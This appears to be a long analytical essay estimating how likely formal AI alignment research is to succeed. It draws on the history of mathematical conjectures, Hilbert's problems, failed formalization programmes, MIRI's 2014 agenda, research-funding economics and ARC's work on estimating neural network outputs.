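A conjecture is a question that somebody has already formalized. Mathematicians who disagree about whether the Goldbach conjecture is true still agree on what would count as a proof. A vague question may have several precise versions, or no useful ones, and people can work for years on a version that leaves out the part they cared about.

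Conjecture data therefore don't cover stating the problem correctly, which is the step that the argument from Turing and Kolmogorov is about. Alignment requires both stating the problem and solving it, so the rates above are probably too optimistic, because they cover only the solving. For stating the problem alone, they could be too pessimistic, since a good definition doesn't always need a hard proof. Bergal offers the data as a guide to theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones.

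### Hilbert's list of 1900

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems for the new century. The list is a much better sample than a list of successes, because he chose the problems without knowing the outcomes. It still isn't a random sample, since his reputation drew people to these problems and he presumably left out questions he thought hopeless.

*Open problems in mathematical physics* (2017) sorts the list by outcome. Of the twenty clearly stated problems, ten then had a generally accepted resolution, seven had one that some mathematicians disputed, and three were open, including the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). With that proof,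 the count is eleven accepted resolutions, seven disputed ones and two open problems.

The other three are the fourth and twenty-third problems, which the survey describes as too vague ever to be called solved, and the sixth, which asks for axioms for physics. None of the three has a generally accepted complete solution. Three problems are too few to give a rate, and a problem can hardly count as solved once a reviewer has judged it too vague to have a solution. But a forecaster who used Hilbert's whole list as evidence about formalization would be relying mostly on the twenty problems that needed the least formalization.

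The sixth problem is the most useful one here. Hilbert wanted axioms for the sciences in which mathematics already mattered, above all "the theory of probabilities and mechanics". Gorban (2018), in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, describes it as a "programmatic call" but notes that Hilbert also named two specific tasks. The first was to find axioms for probability, and the second was to derive the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms, using Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical description of a gas as an intermediate step.

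Kolmogorov published axioms for probability in 1933, and Soares's list of precedents includes him for that work. The second task took until 2025. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) write in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* that mathematicians took some time even to turn the step from atoms to Boltzmann's equation into a concrete question. Harold Grad did this by specifying a limit in which the number of particles N grows while their diameter ε shrinks, with Nε² held fixed in three dimensions. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved the step for very short times. Deng, Hani and Ma extended his result to long times and joined it to existing results on the step from Boltzmann's equation to fluids. Mathematicians formalized this problem decades before they completed the proof, and the proof took longer than the formalization.

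Both tasks could be classified differently. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the new proof completes the chain for the first time, for a gas in one particular setting. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts that the mathematics is rigorous but objects to the physics. One objection is that the particles' share of the total volume, proportional to Nε³, shrinks to zero in Grad's limit. The theorem therefore starts from an extremely thin gas, whereas the molecules of a liquid such as water are packed together.

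Kolmogorov's success was also limited. By 1933 physicists were already using a different kind of probability in quantum mechanics, and Gorban reports that Richard Feynman did not explain the conflict to a large audience of probabilists until 1950. Many versions of axioms for quantum probability came later. *The solution of the Sixth Hilbert Problem* (2018) quotes Benjamin Yandell, who called the word "mechanics" "a Trojan horse" because Hilbert had put no limit on what it covered.

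One sentence from 1900 led to a famous success after 33 years and a contested one after 125, and its general request remains open. Someone who collects successes a century later includes Kolmogorov's and omits the rest.

### Programmes that historians remember

Outside Hilbert's list, most of the record consists of programmes that people happen to discuss. Bolinska and Martin (2021) argue in *The tragedy of the canon* that philosophers of science collected their historical examples haphazardly, and that cases often became standard for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. One example is the story that Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light won a prize competition because it predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. John Worrall checked the sources and found that the judges were more impressed by how well the theory explained effects they already knew about.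 Accounts of famous failures of formalization also need to be checked against the original sources.

Gottfried Leibniz spent his life working on a universal language for concepts and a calculus for reasoning in it. Nobody has used such a language on the scale he imagined, and Gottlob Frege, who built modern logic partly with Leibniz's aim in mind, thought the idea was too ambitious for Leibniz to get past the preparatory steps. Dohl (2025) disputes the usual verdict, arguing that scholars have judged the project by the standards of later mathematical logic and that parts they neglected are becoming relevant to knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores facts in a form programs can reason with. A biographical entry on Leibniz at CHLT, an online archive, also describes the plan as at least partly practicable.

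Hilbert's programme, a separate project from his sixth problem, is the best-known failure. According to Zach (2005), *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Hilbert proposed in 1921 to put classical mathematics into axiomatic systems and then prove, by restricted "finitary" methods, that those systems contain no contradictions. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 showed that this was impossible as Hilbert had conceived it, but Zach also credits the programme with many partial successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* suggests that a version is feasible under a wider notion of "finitary", though some regard this as too great a departure from the original. Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, calls the claim that Gödel decisively refuted the programme a popular narrative, since Hilbert's school went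 on producing consistency proofs for decades and Gödel himself pursued a modified version in 1958.

Hilbert's programme is also hard to count as either a success or a failure. According to Zach (2006), research within it led directly to Church and Turing's proof that no procedure can decide every question of logic. Turing introduced his machines in that proof. A critic could therefore count the programme as a failure while a supporter counts Turing's work as a success, even though both are describing results of the same effort.

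Four other programmes often come up:

- Rudolf Carnap tried from the 1940s to define by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His early systems gave every universal law a probability of zero in an infinite world. Jaakko Hintikka later repaired that defect, and Solomonoff, who had studied under Carnap, took up the broader aim.
- Clark Hull published postulates and equations for learning in 1943, from which he hoped to derive the behaviour of animals. Most psychologists had abandoned the system by the 1960s, though later mathematical rules for learning owe something to it.
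- Joseph Woodger rewrote parts of biology in symbolic logic in 1937, and few biologists used the result. Daniel Nicholson and Richard Gawne have argued that philosophers misjudged his work as a whole.
- In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman applied René Thom's catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden jumps, to subjects such as prison riots and stock market crashes. Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked these applications as unsupported, and Zeeman defended them. The underlying mathematics is sound and has uses in optics.

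Some of the successes are open to question too. Pearl's account of causality is Muehlhauser's main example of philosophy becoming mathematics, yet Scott Garrabrant of MIRI later developed an alternative. Pearl's method starts from a set of variables already chosen. Garrabrant's "finite factored sets" start from the possible outcomes and the ways of dividing them up, so the choice of variables becomes part of the problem. This suggests that Pearl left out part of the original question, though it doesn't make his theorems wrong.

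| Programme | Result | How it got onto the list | Who disputes the result, or why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms for probability (1900) | Succeeded in 1933 | Hilbert named it in advance | Quantum mechanics needed a different theory |
| From atoms to fluids (1900) | Partly succeeded in 2025 | Hilbert named it in advance | Gao, on physical grounds |
| Pearl's causality (1990s) | Succeeded as mathematics | Famous success | Garrabrant on completeness, Cannell on practical reach |
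| Leibniz's universal language (17th century) | Failed as a whole | Famous failure | Dohl |
| Hilbert's programme (1921) | Failed as first stated | Famous failure | Mackereth |
| Carnap's inductive logic (1940s) | Failed as first stated | Famous failure | Hintikka repaired part of it |
| Hull's learning theory (1943) | Failed | Famous failure | Later learning rules owe something to it |
| Woodger's axiomatic biology (1937) | Failed | Famous failure | Nicholson and Gawne, on his wider legacy |
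| Applied catastrophe theory (1970s) | Failed in social science | Famous failure | Zeeman |

Three of the table's nine rows are full or partial successes, but one third is not a reliable estimate of the success rate. Six rows are included because people remember them as failures, and adding information theory and game theory would raise the share of successes. Only Hilbert's two tasks were on a list before anyone knew the result. The other rows are more useful for showing how formalizations fail than for estimating how often they do. Most of these programmes produced mathematics that somebody used later, but left open the question that had motivated them.

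### Failures can be cherry-picked too

Philosophers of science have argued about a list of this kind. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed twelve theories and theoretical entities, including phlogiston and the ether, that scientists once found successful and later gave up. Others used the list to support the "pessimistic induction", the argument that most current theories will probably turn out to be false because most past ones did.

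Like Seungbae Park and Ludwig Fahrbach, Mizrahi objects in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* that Laudan's examples were never a random sample. Mizrahi says they "were cherry-picked" to argue against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Fahrbach adds that scientists had abandoned every theory on the list more than a century ago, in a period that accounts for only the first 5% of all scientific work.

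To replace the list, Mizrahi searched an Oxford dictionary of chemistry, an Oxford dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. Scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned 3 (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and are debating 5.

Drawing entries at random keeps Mizrahi's own preferences out of the sample, but not those of the dictionaries' editors. A modern chemistry dictionary explains the terms chemists use now, so it will list molecules and ions no matter what share of past ideas failed. Mizrahi points out that these books also cover discarded theories, and a few turned up in his sample. But the editors knew which ideas had lasted when they chose the entries, so 80% is probably too high an estimate of how often scientific ideas last. K. Brad Wray described an earlier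 sample by Mizrahi as preliminary, which seems fair for this one too. A better test would draw its entries from a dictionary printed in 1850.

A critic of formalization who cites Leibniz, Hull and Woodger repeats Laudan's mistake. Those examples should not lower the earlier forecaster's 35% estimate, just as Turing and Shannon should not raise it.

### What became of MIRI's problems of 2014

Alignment research has its own list of problems that predates the results. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides MIRI's technical agenda into six areas containing fourteen named technical problems, plus one labelled philosophical.

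They chose problems concrete enough for immediate progress, which should raise the success rate. They also left out topics that others were already working on, such as software verification, which should lower it. They wrote that progress on the problems seemed possible in the near future, but that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved".

The clearest success came in logical uncertainty, the study of how to reason about mathematical statements one has not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, an algorithm that treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They proved that the prices settle on a consistent set of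 beliefs and often become accurate long before anyone finds a proof. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but in theory it answers most of the agenda's questions in this area.

Going by the later literature, the six areas stand roughly as follows.

| Area | What the 2014 agenda asked | State by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find the things its goals refer to in what it has learned? | Partial theories of the first, such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. The second is open, and returned in 2021 in work on "eliciting latent knowledge" |
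| Decision theory | What would have happened if a program had done something it never does? | Open. Functional decision theory (2017) relies on an answer without supplying one |
| Logical uncertainty | What probabilities should a limited reasoner give to unproved statements? | Largely answered in theory by logical induction |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent justifiably trust a smarter successor? | Partial. Logical inductors learn to trust their own later beliefs |
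| Error-tolerant design | How can an agent accept correction or shutdown, and keep its side effects small? | Partial results, mostly in toy settings |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what its operators want, and notice what its training data leave out? | Developers train models on human judgements. The formal questions are mostly open |

By a generous count, two of the fourteen problems, both in logical uncertainty, have an answer in theory, and several others have partial answers. The problems overlap, so they provide less evidence than fourteen independent cases would. Soares and Fallenstein expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be necessary for progress on decision theory. Such a theory appeared two years later, but the central problem of decision theory is still open.

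MIRI itself has mostly moved on from its 2014 agenda. Bourgon, its chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the institute concentrated on the mathematics of agents from 2013, then turned in 2017 to a new line of research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this later push had "largely failed", but he was judging the work begun in 2017, not the 2014 agenda. Bourgon says more broadly that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem requires. In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its main priorities. In December 2024 a member of its communications team wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

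A forecaster has to decide whether to count the unanswered problems as failures or as censored cases. MIRI didn't show that any of them was impossible. Its staff have said they broadened their research mainly because they came to expect AGI sooner, while still thinking more work on the mathematics would be useful. Bourgon also mentions that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about AI than the institute expected. Neither reason is evidence of how hard the problems are, which favours treating them as censored.

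But MIRI also stopped because the work ahead looked longer than the time available, and that depends on how hard the problems are. Treating MIRI's unanswered problems as ordinary censored cases therefore probably overstates somewhat how tractable formal alignment work is, though by much less than leaving them out would.

### Directions that went quiet

A dataset published in 2026 records 323 events from across the field of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers and grants, and sorts them into 18 research directions. The share of events in one group of directions, "foundations and strategy", fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The group includes forecasting, value learning and broad thinking about humanity's future as well as the mathematics of agents, so its decline isn't a measure of formal research alone.

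A line of research can remain active even when the dataset records no recent events for it. The last event for reward modelling, which trains a system on a learned measure of what people prefer, dates from 2017. Yet the technique became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train language models, and a search for papers on that and related methods finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Counting the lack of events after 2017 as a failure would misclassify one of the field's greatest practical successes. The mathematics of agents also has only one recent event, MIRI's change of mission in 2024. Researchers still publish papers on it, but it has not become standard practice anywhere, as reward modelling has.

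The compiler also assembled the list in hindsight and searched recent years far more thoroughly than early ones. Projects that started before 2013 and left no trace are probably missing, so the list itself probably has survivorship bias.

The percentages exaggerate the decline. Foundations and strategy accounted for six of the nine events in the first period (67%) and about five of the 82 events other than grants in the last (6%). The number of recorded events in this category hardly changed, and its share fell mainly because the compiler recorded many more events of other kinds.

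## Whether deliberate effort and funding set alignment apart

Supporters of the argument from history can accept all these corrections and still think the estimate is too low. Many past formalizations came from a few people with little money. Turing was 23 when he submitted his 1936 paper on computation, and he had no research programme behind him. Alignment has donors, salaries and organisations dedicated to it. If a few individuals achieved so much, a success rate based on their record should understate what a deliberate, funded field can do.

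Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019). He expects problems that make sense on paper to be either impossible or fairly easy. Among random problems about algorithms, he said, many are impossible, many of the rest can be solved with a year of effort, and many of the remainder with ten or a hundred years. He could think of few clean problems that still looked very hard after society had worked on them for ten years. One was factoring large numbers, on which people have made gradual progress. Hardly anyone had worked on alignment, so he learned little about its difficulty from the lack of a solution. He guessed that a thousand people working full time for 20 years could halve the risk, though he called all his numbers "very made up".

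Christiano's pattern resembles the Pareto model. If "many" means half, so that each tenfold increase in effort solves half of the remaining problems, then α is 0.3 and a doubling of effort has a 19% chance of success, the same as the estimate from the conjectures on Wikipedia. An optimist like Christiano and a forecaster with a list of conjectures could therefore agree about how hard problems are and disagree only about how much work people will do. Christiano also thought that messier problems take more work, and alignment is messy because it has no formal statement that most researchers accept.

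### Ten times the effort for ten years

Conjectures have a half-life of 117 years in AI Impacts' data, but that is a rate per year at whatever effort mathematicians happened to make. To apply it to a field that works harder, a forecaster has to decide how the yearly rate responds to effort. Let h be the historical rate, m the multiple of historical effort, and λ (lambda) an exponent for how much the extra effort helps. Then

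chance of success within T years = 1 − e^(−h·m^λ·T)

A half-life of 117 years makes h equal to ln 2/117, or 0.0059. Ten times the effort multiplies the rate by ten if λ is 1, but only by 3.2 if λ is 0.5, because the rate then grows with the square root of effort.

| Effort | λ | Multiple of the historical rate | Chance of success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | any | 1 | 6% |
| Ten times historical | 0.2 | 1.6 | 9% |
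| Ten times historical | 0.5 | 3.2 | 17% |
| Ten times historical | 1 | 10 | 45% |

Even the 45% is too high if the Pareto model is right, because the formula keeps the rate constant no matter how much work has failed. Suppose, as before, that the total work on a conjecture normally grows by 2% a year. An ordinary decade adds about 22% to the total. A decade at ten times the effort adds about 220%, bringing the total to 3.2 times what it was. With α at 0.3, the chance of success is 1 − 3.2^(−0.3), or 29%. The extra effort gets the work done sooner, but it doesn't change how much work the problem needs.

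Funding therefore raises the chance of solving alignment by a given date without raising its tractability. A doubling of total work has a 19% chance of success however much funding the field has. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, one more researcher matters less in a field that has already done more work. Supporters can't argue both that alignment is easy because few people have tried and that it will soon be solved because many are trying, unless they say which describes the field now.

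### How quickly the returns diminish

The choice of λ matters a great deal, since it moves the ten-year chance from 9% to 45%. Economists have tried to measure it for research in general. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the usual equation:

(1/A)·(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. It falls below 1 when they duplicate each other's work or compete for the same ideas, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

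Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average λ of about 0.2. Taken literally, this puts the ten-year chance at 9%. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure effort by research labour, which is closer to a count of alignment researchers. They are also higher with instrumental variables, which use outside causes of changes in effort to separate the effect of effort from other influences. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so this average itself needs correcting for survivorship bias.

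No single value should carry much weight. Erdil and colleagues point out that researchers often can't find a measure of effort that fits the data better than λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. This mostly reflects how poor the data are. Their record of Stockfish, a chess program, contains a large jump in efficiency in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A count of people working on chess programs would miss most of the research behind that jump. In a young field, a narrow count also starts from a low base, so it can grow much faster than a broad one. If it overstates the growth in effort, each unit of effort looks less productive.

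Borrowing λ from the equation is also a rough analogy, because the equation describes steady improvement in a technology, while alignment in the Pareto model is a single problem that is either solved or not. A square root gives added effort more credit than the published average does and still allows for a good deal of duplicated work, so 17% seems a reasonable figure to use.

### Failed programmes had effort and money too

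The comparison between lone geniuses and a funded field also gets the history partly wrong, because both the successes and the failures include well-supported people and people working nearly alone. Among the failures, Hilbert's programme was one of the most deliberate efforts in mathematics. He announced the goal, led one of the best mathematics departments in the world and recruited very able people to pursue it. Clark Hull developed his theory of learning at Yale's Institute of Human Relations, which had Rockefeller money. Leibniz and Woodger failed without much help. Among the successes, Shannon worked at Bell Labs, a rich industrial laboratory, while Turing and Kolmogorov had little beyond their university posts.

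Soares's own account makes it harder to treat deliberate effort as new. Writing when MIRI had three researchers, he credited the formalization of probability to "a concerted effort by Kolmogorov and others" and said that many people who set out to lay the foundations of a new field have succeeded. If the precedents were deliberate attempts, alignment belongs in the same reference class, and a forecaster who uses their success rate has already accounted for deliberate effort.

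She could still adjust for effort and funding if deliberate, funded attempts succeeded more often than others. Suppose eight in ten successes and six in ten failures had such support. The likelihood ratio would be 8/6, or 1.33, which would raise her 35% estimate to 42%. If the two shares were equal, the estimate would not change. Nobody has measured these shares, and the few cases above give little reason to expect a large difference.

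Prize programmes are a useful check on what deliberate effort achieves, because each prize is meant to bring about a particular invention. *Prestige and Profit* examines the prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered in Britain between 1750 and 1850. Important discoveries later tended to appear in areas where the Society had offered fewer prizes. The Society eventually called its efforts "futile", blamed its own hostility to patents and began lobbying for a stronger patent system.

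Another British programme, the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions, did better. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the competitions from 1839 to 1939 in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*. They found that the prizes drew many more competitors and that patent quality rose too. The effect on patents was clearest when the Society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule matters because organisers who choose their own categories may pick technologies that are already advancing, and the prize then gets credit for progress that would have happened anyway.

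### What research money has bought

The same difficulty affects any comparison of well-funded fields with poorly funded ones. Funders prefer fields that look promising, so a well-funded field may do well even if the money makes no difference. A fair test needs funding that is allocated partly by chance.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such money at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees there score grant applications, and each institute then funds the best-scoring ones until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are very similar to those just below it. If an area of research happens to have more of its borderline applications above the cutoff than expected, it gets extra funding that has little to do with its promise.

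For the years 1980 to 2012, Azoulay and colleagues traced these windfalls to the scientific papers the grants supported, and then to the patents that cited those papers. They also looked for patents on related subjects that cited none of this work, in case public money had merely replaced private research. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by private firms, or about one patent for every two or three grants. Half of those patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

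This is good evidence that funding causes useful research. But a patent is a modest result, and medicine produces thousands of them, while a solution to alignment may need a single idea that nobody has had. The spillovers are a drawback for a funder who wants progress on one problem, since much of the benefit may go to other problems. They could also help alignment, if work in neighbouring fields is useful there.

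Funding seems to increase the amount of research more reliably than its quality. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* found that more funding led to more papers in NIH-funded laboratories, but the average paper was cited about as often as before. Better-funded laboratories did have better top papers. But good papers were linked as strongly to later funding as to earlier funding, which suggests that good work attracts money. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found only a weak correlation between Canadian researchers' grants and their scientific impact, with grants explaining at most 28% of the differences in impact.

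### A thousand extra mathematicians

The best evidence about adding people to a theoretical field comes from the end of the Soviet Union. For decades the Soviet government had kept its mathematicians largely isolated from the West, and Soviet and Western mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After 1992 more than a thousand of them emigrated, many to the United States, which suddenly added many experts to some fields of American mathematics and very few to others.

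In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared the two groups of Americans. Those whose work overlapped with the Soviet specialities became less productive, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased total output. Students with émigré advisers did better than others at the same universities, but students of Americans in the overlapping subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

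The study is better evidence that adding people without new posts achieves little than that λ is close to zero for a field whose budget is growing. The number of university posts and the space in leading journals hardly grew when the émigrés arrived, so newcomers partly displaced people who were already there. An alignment funder who adds mathematicians to speed up formal work pays for new posts, which should produce a better result. Total publications are also a poor measure of whether anyone solved a hard problem.

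New posts have to attract people from other work, and getting researchers to change subject is expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early estimate by the economist Kyle Myers, based on NIH programmes that invited work on particular topics. Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers still found large switching costs in the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), but he also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose work may more than repay the expense. Ten times the money could therefore attract far fewer than ten times the people, even if some of them are unusually good.

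Very large programmes have affected the economy. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that American research spending in the Second World War created clusters of technology firms whose effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to isolate unexpected spending on the space race. That spending increased output and employment in space-related industries, but had only modest effects on the economy as a whole. We can learn little about λ for a single goal from these results, because an economist measuring growth in manufacturing could have entirely missed that NASA reached the Moon.

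### How much work has gone into alignment so far

The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to compare alignment with three other problems by counting person-years of full-time work.

| Problem | Person-years | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and AI safety | 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle value of about 10,000 | 25 years from 2001 | Unsolved |
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 200 years to 1900 | Reasonably safe engines |
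| Apollo, including earlier rocketry | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years to 1972 | Six landings on the Moon |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 years from 1971 | Unsolved |

These numbers are rough, and AI models produced most of them. In one pair of attempts at the same question about alignment, Claude estimated 4,500 to 12,000 and ChatGPT estimated 12,000 to 26,000. The essay doesn't clearly explain the gap, and its final range runs from the lowest answer to the highest. The count also covers all kinds of safety research, only a small part of which went into formalization.

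The totals at least show that alignment has had far fewer resources than the Apollo programme. Christiano's guess of a thousand people for 20 years comes to 20,000 person-years, and on the middle estimate the field has already done half of that.

People may have put about 10,000 person-years into alignment so far. After that much work, engineers had nearly finished making steam engines safe, while rocket engineers, who reached the same total around 1950, were still learning from captured German missiles. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo. But steam engines and Apollo are both successes, so the comparison repeats the mistake that critics find in the list of Turing and Shannon. A fairer set would include expensive unfinished projects, such as Cotton-Barratt's example of an economical fusion reactor.

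P versus NP is the most useful comparison for formal work. It has received at most 40%, and perhaps only 10%, as much effort as steam-engine safety, yet adding many more people to it would be difficult. The essay attributes that difficulty to the kind of work involved. Apollo was enormous, but managers could divide it into tasks and hire people to do them, whereas P versus NP may need a new idea that only a few people are equipped to find. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point about problems that break into parts. One part may contain almost all the difficulty, in which case solving the others barely helps.

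The history of steam engines includes both kinds of work. Developing thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy, took an estimated 500 to 1,200 person-years, or about 4% of the total, and boiler inspectors account for most of the rest. A small group can evidently produce an important theory, as supporters of formalization have always said. But a large budget is therefore weak evidence that a theory will follow, because most of the money may go to the equivalent of boiler inspections, which alignment may well need too.

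### How far the reply raises the estimate

The tenfold example is about right for alignment as a whole. Mathematicians have spent an average of roughly 80 person-years a year on P versus NP. Technical AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time staff in 2025, and many academics also work on alignment. If the field stays at least that large, its effort will be close to ten times what P versus NP has received. Under the square-root assumption, this raises the chance of success in ten years from 6% to about 17%. Plausible values range from 9%, at the average published λ, to 29%, if no extra effort is lost to duplication. The reply therefore raises the forecast, and uncertainty about λ makes its range considerably wider.

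The multiple could be larger, because P versus NP is famous and most conjectures get less attention. If a typical conjecture received a tenth as much work, alignment's effort would be a hundred times the historical level, and the square-root assumption would give as much as 45%. But all these figures come from problems that were already precisely stated, and alignment researchers still have to state theirs precisely.

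The increase mostly disappears for formal work alone. At most a few dozen people do it full time, fewer than have worked on P versus NP in an average year. A forecaster who credits formal work with the whole field's budget is counting effort that went elsewhere. At its present size, its chance of success within ten years probably stays near 6%, and the chance that a doubling succeeds is still 19%.

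## Whether empirical feedback and AI labour set alignment apart

Supporters of formal work also reply to the critics that alignment researchers can test an idea on a real AI model, often within hours, and can have AI systems do part of the research. Leibniz had neither advantage, nor did Turing in 1936. If earlier attempts failed because nobody could test them or do enough of the work, their success rate is a poor guide to alignment. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the field.

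The strength of this reply depends on what the tests can detect. Suppose a researcher wants a model to stop flattering people. She writes a benchmark of fixed questions in which users state false beliefs, and counts how often the model agrees. She can try fifty training methods and soon learn which one scores best, which gives her feedback on the problem as she stated it. But the benchmark may miss what bothered her in the first place. For example, a model could correct factual errors and still praise every business plan, and its score would not show this. To find out whether she stated the right problem, she has to use the model herself, listen to a critic, or notice that her definition allows something absurd.

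The argument from Turing and Kolmogorov is mainly about stating problems, so feedback on stated problems answers only part of the survivorship critique.

### Earlier formalizers who had experiments

Empirical feedback only partly sets alignment apart, because several of the historical successes had it too. Erlang worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company and could compare his formulas with the calls passing through its exchanges. Shannon developed information theory at a company with a telephone network and estimated the redundancy of English from printed text. Pearl could run his graphical models on a computer and test whether they gave better inferences than the expert systems of the time. The founders of thermodynamics had steam engines to study. Turing's 1936 paper is a better example of success without experiments. Kolmogorov's axioms come close, although gamblers and insurers had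 been testing the older rules of probability for centuries.

Some of the failures also had plenty of feedback. Clark Hull's laboratory ran experiments on rats, and he revised his postulates as the results came in. The experiments helped him adjust his equations, but helped him much less in deciding whether a rat learning a maze was the right starting point for a general theory of behaviour.

A base rate taken from these attempts therefore already includes some credit for empirical feedback. It includes none for AI labour, which is new.

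### ARC's search for a testable goal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is a good test of the reply because it changed its formal agenda to get better feedback. ARC wants to explain why neural networks behave as they do. It expects the explanations to be as large as the networks and unreadable to people, so it is trying to invent algorithms that can use them.

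For years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had trouble saying when an explanation was good enough. David Matolcsi, a researcher there from 2023 to 2025, calls this "a little fuzzy" in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, and says that ARC chose two practical tasks to make it more concrete. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the sharper goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same computation. Before that, ARC had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress.

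Random sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. If the output is a catastrophe detector's verdict, 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other, the average estimates the probability of catastrophe. Sampling is impractical when that probability is tiny. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds once in a million runs. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see all three at once. Someone who could tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

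ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling. With time for N runs, sampling has an expected squared error of

(variance of the network's output) / N

ARC wants an algorithm that matches this in the same time, using an explanation roughly no longer than the network. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it never relies on untried inputs behaving like the ones it has tried. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 trials all give 1. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation outputs 100/2ⁿ, because it has tried only 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. It can output 1 only if someone supplies a reason why the network always gives 1.

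The first version of the principle allowed an explanation that simply contained the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The loophole could be found without an experiment, by asking what the definition allowed, as philosophers do. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its central conjecture is only partly formalized.

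ARC also gave up some realism to get its clearer feedback. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, the team moved on to theoretical work on simpler models, such as networks with random weights.

### What ARC achieved in 2026

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the new goal for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function to each resulting number, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues drew the weights at random and estimated that particular network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve.

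Their algorithm never runs an input through the network. It keeps track of how the numbers at each layer are distributed, using statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow directly from the bell curve.
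2. At each multiplication by weights, update the cumulants with an exact rule.
3. At each simple function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials, work out the new cumulants, and ignore those above a chosen order K.
4. After the last layer, report the mean.

For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² for small enough ε. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested the algorithm on the more common activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

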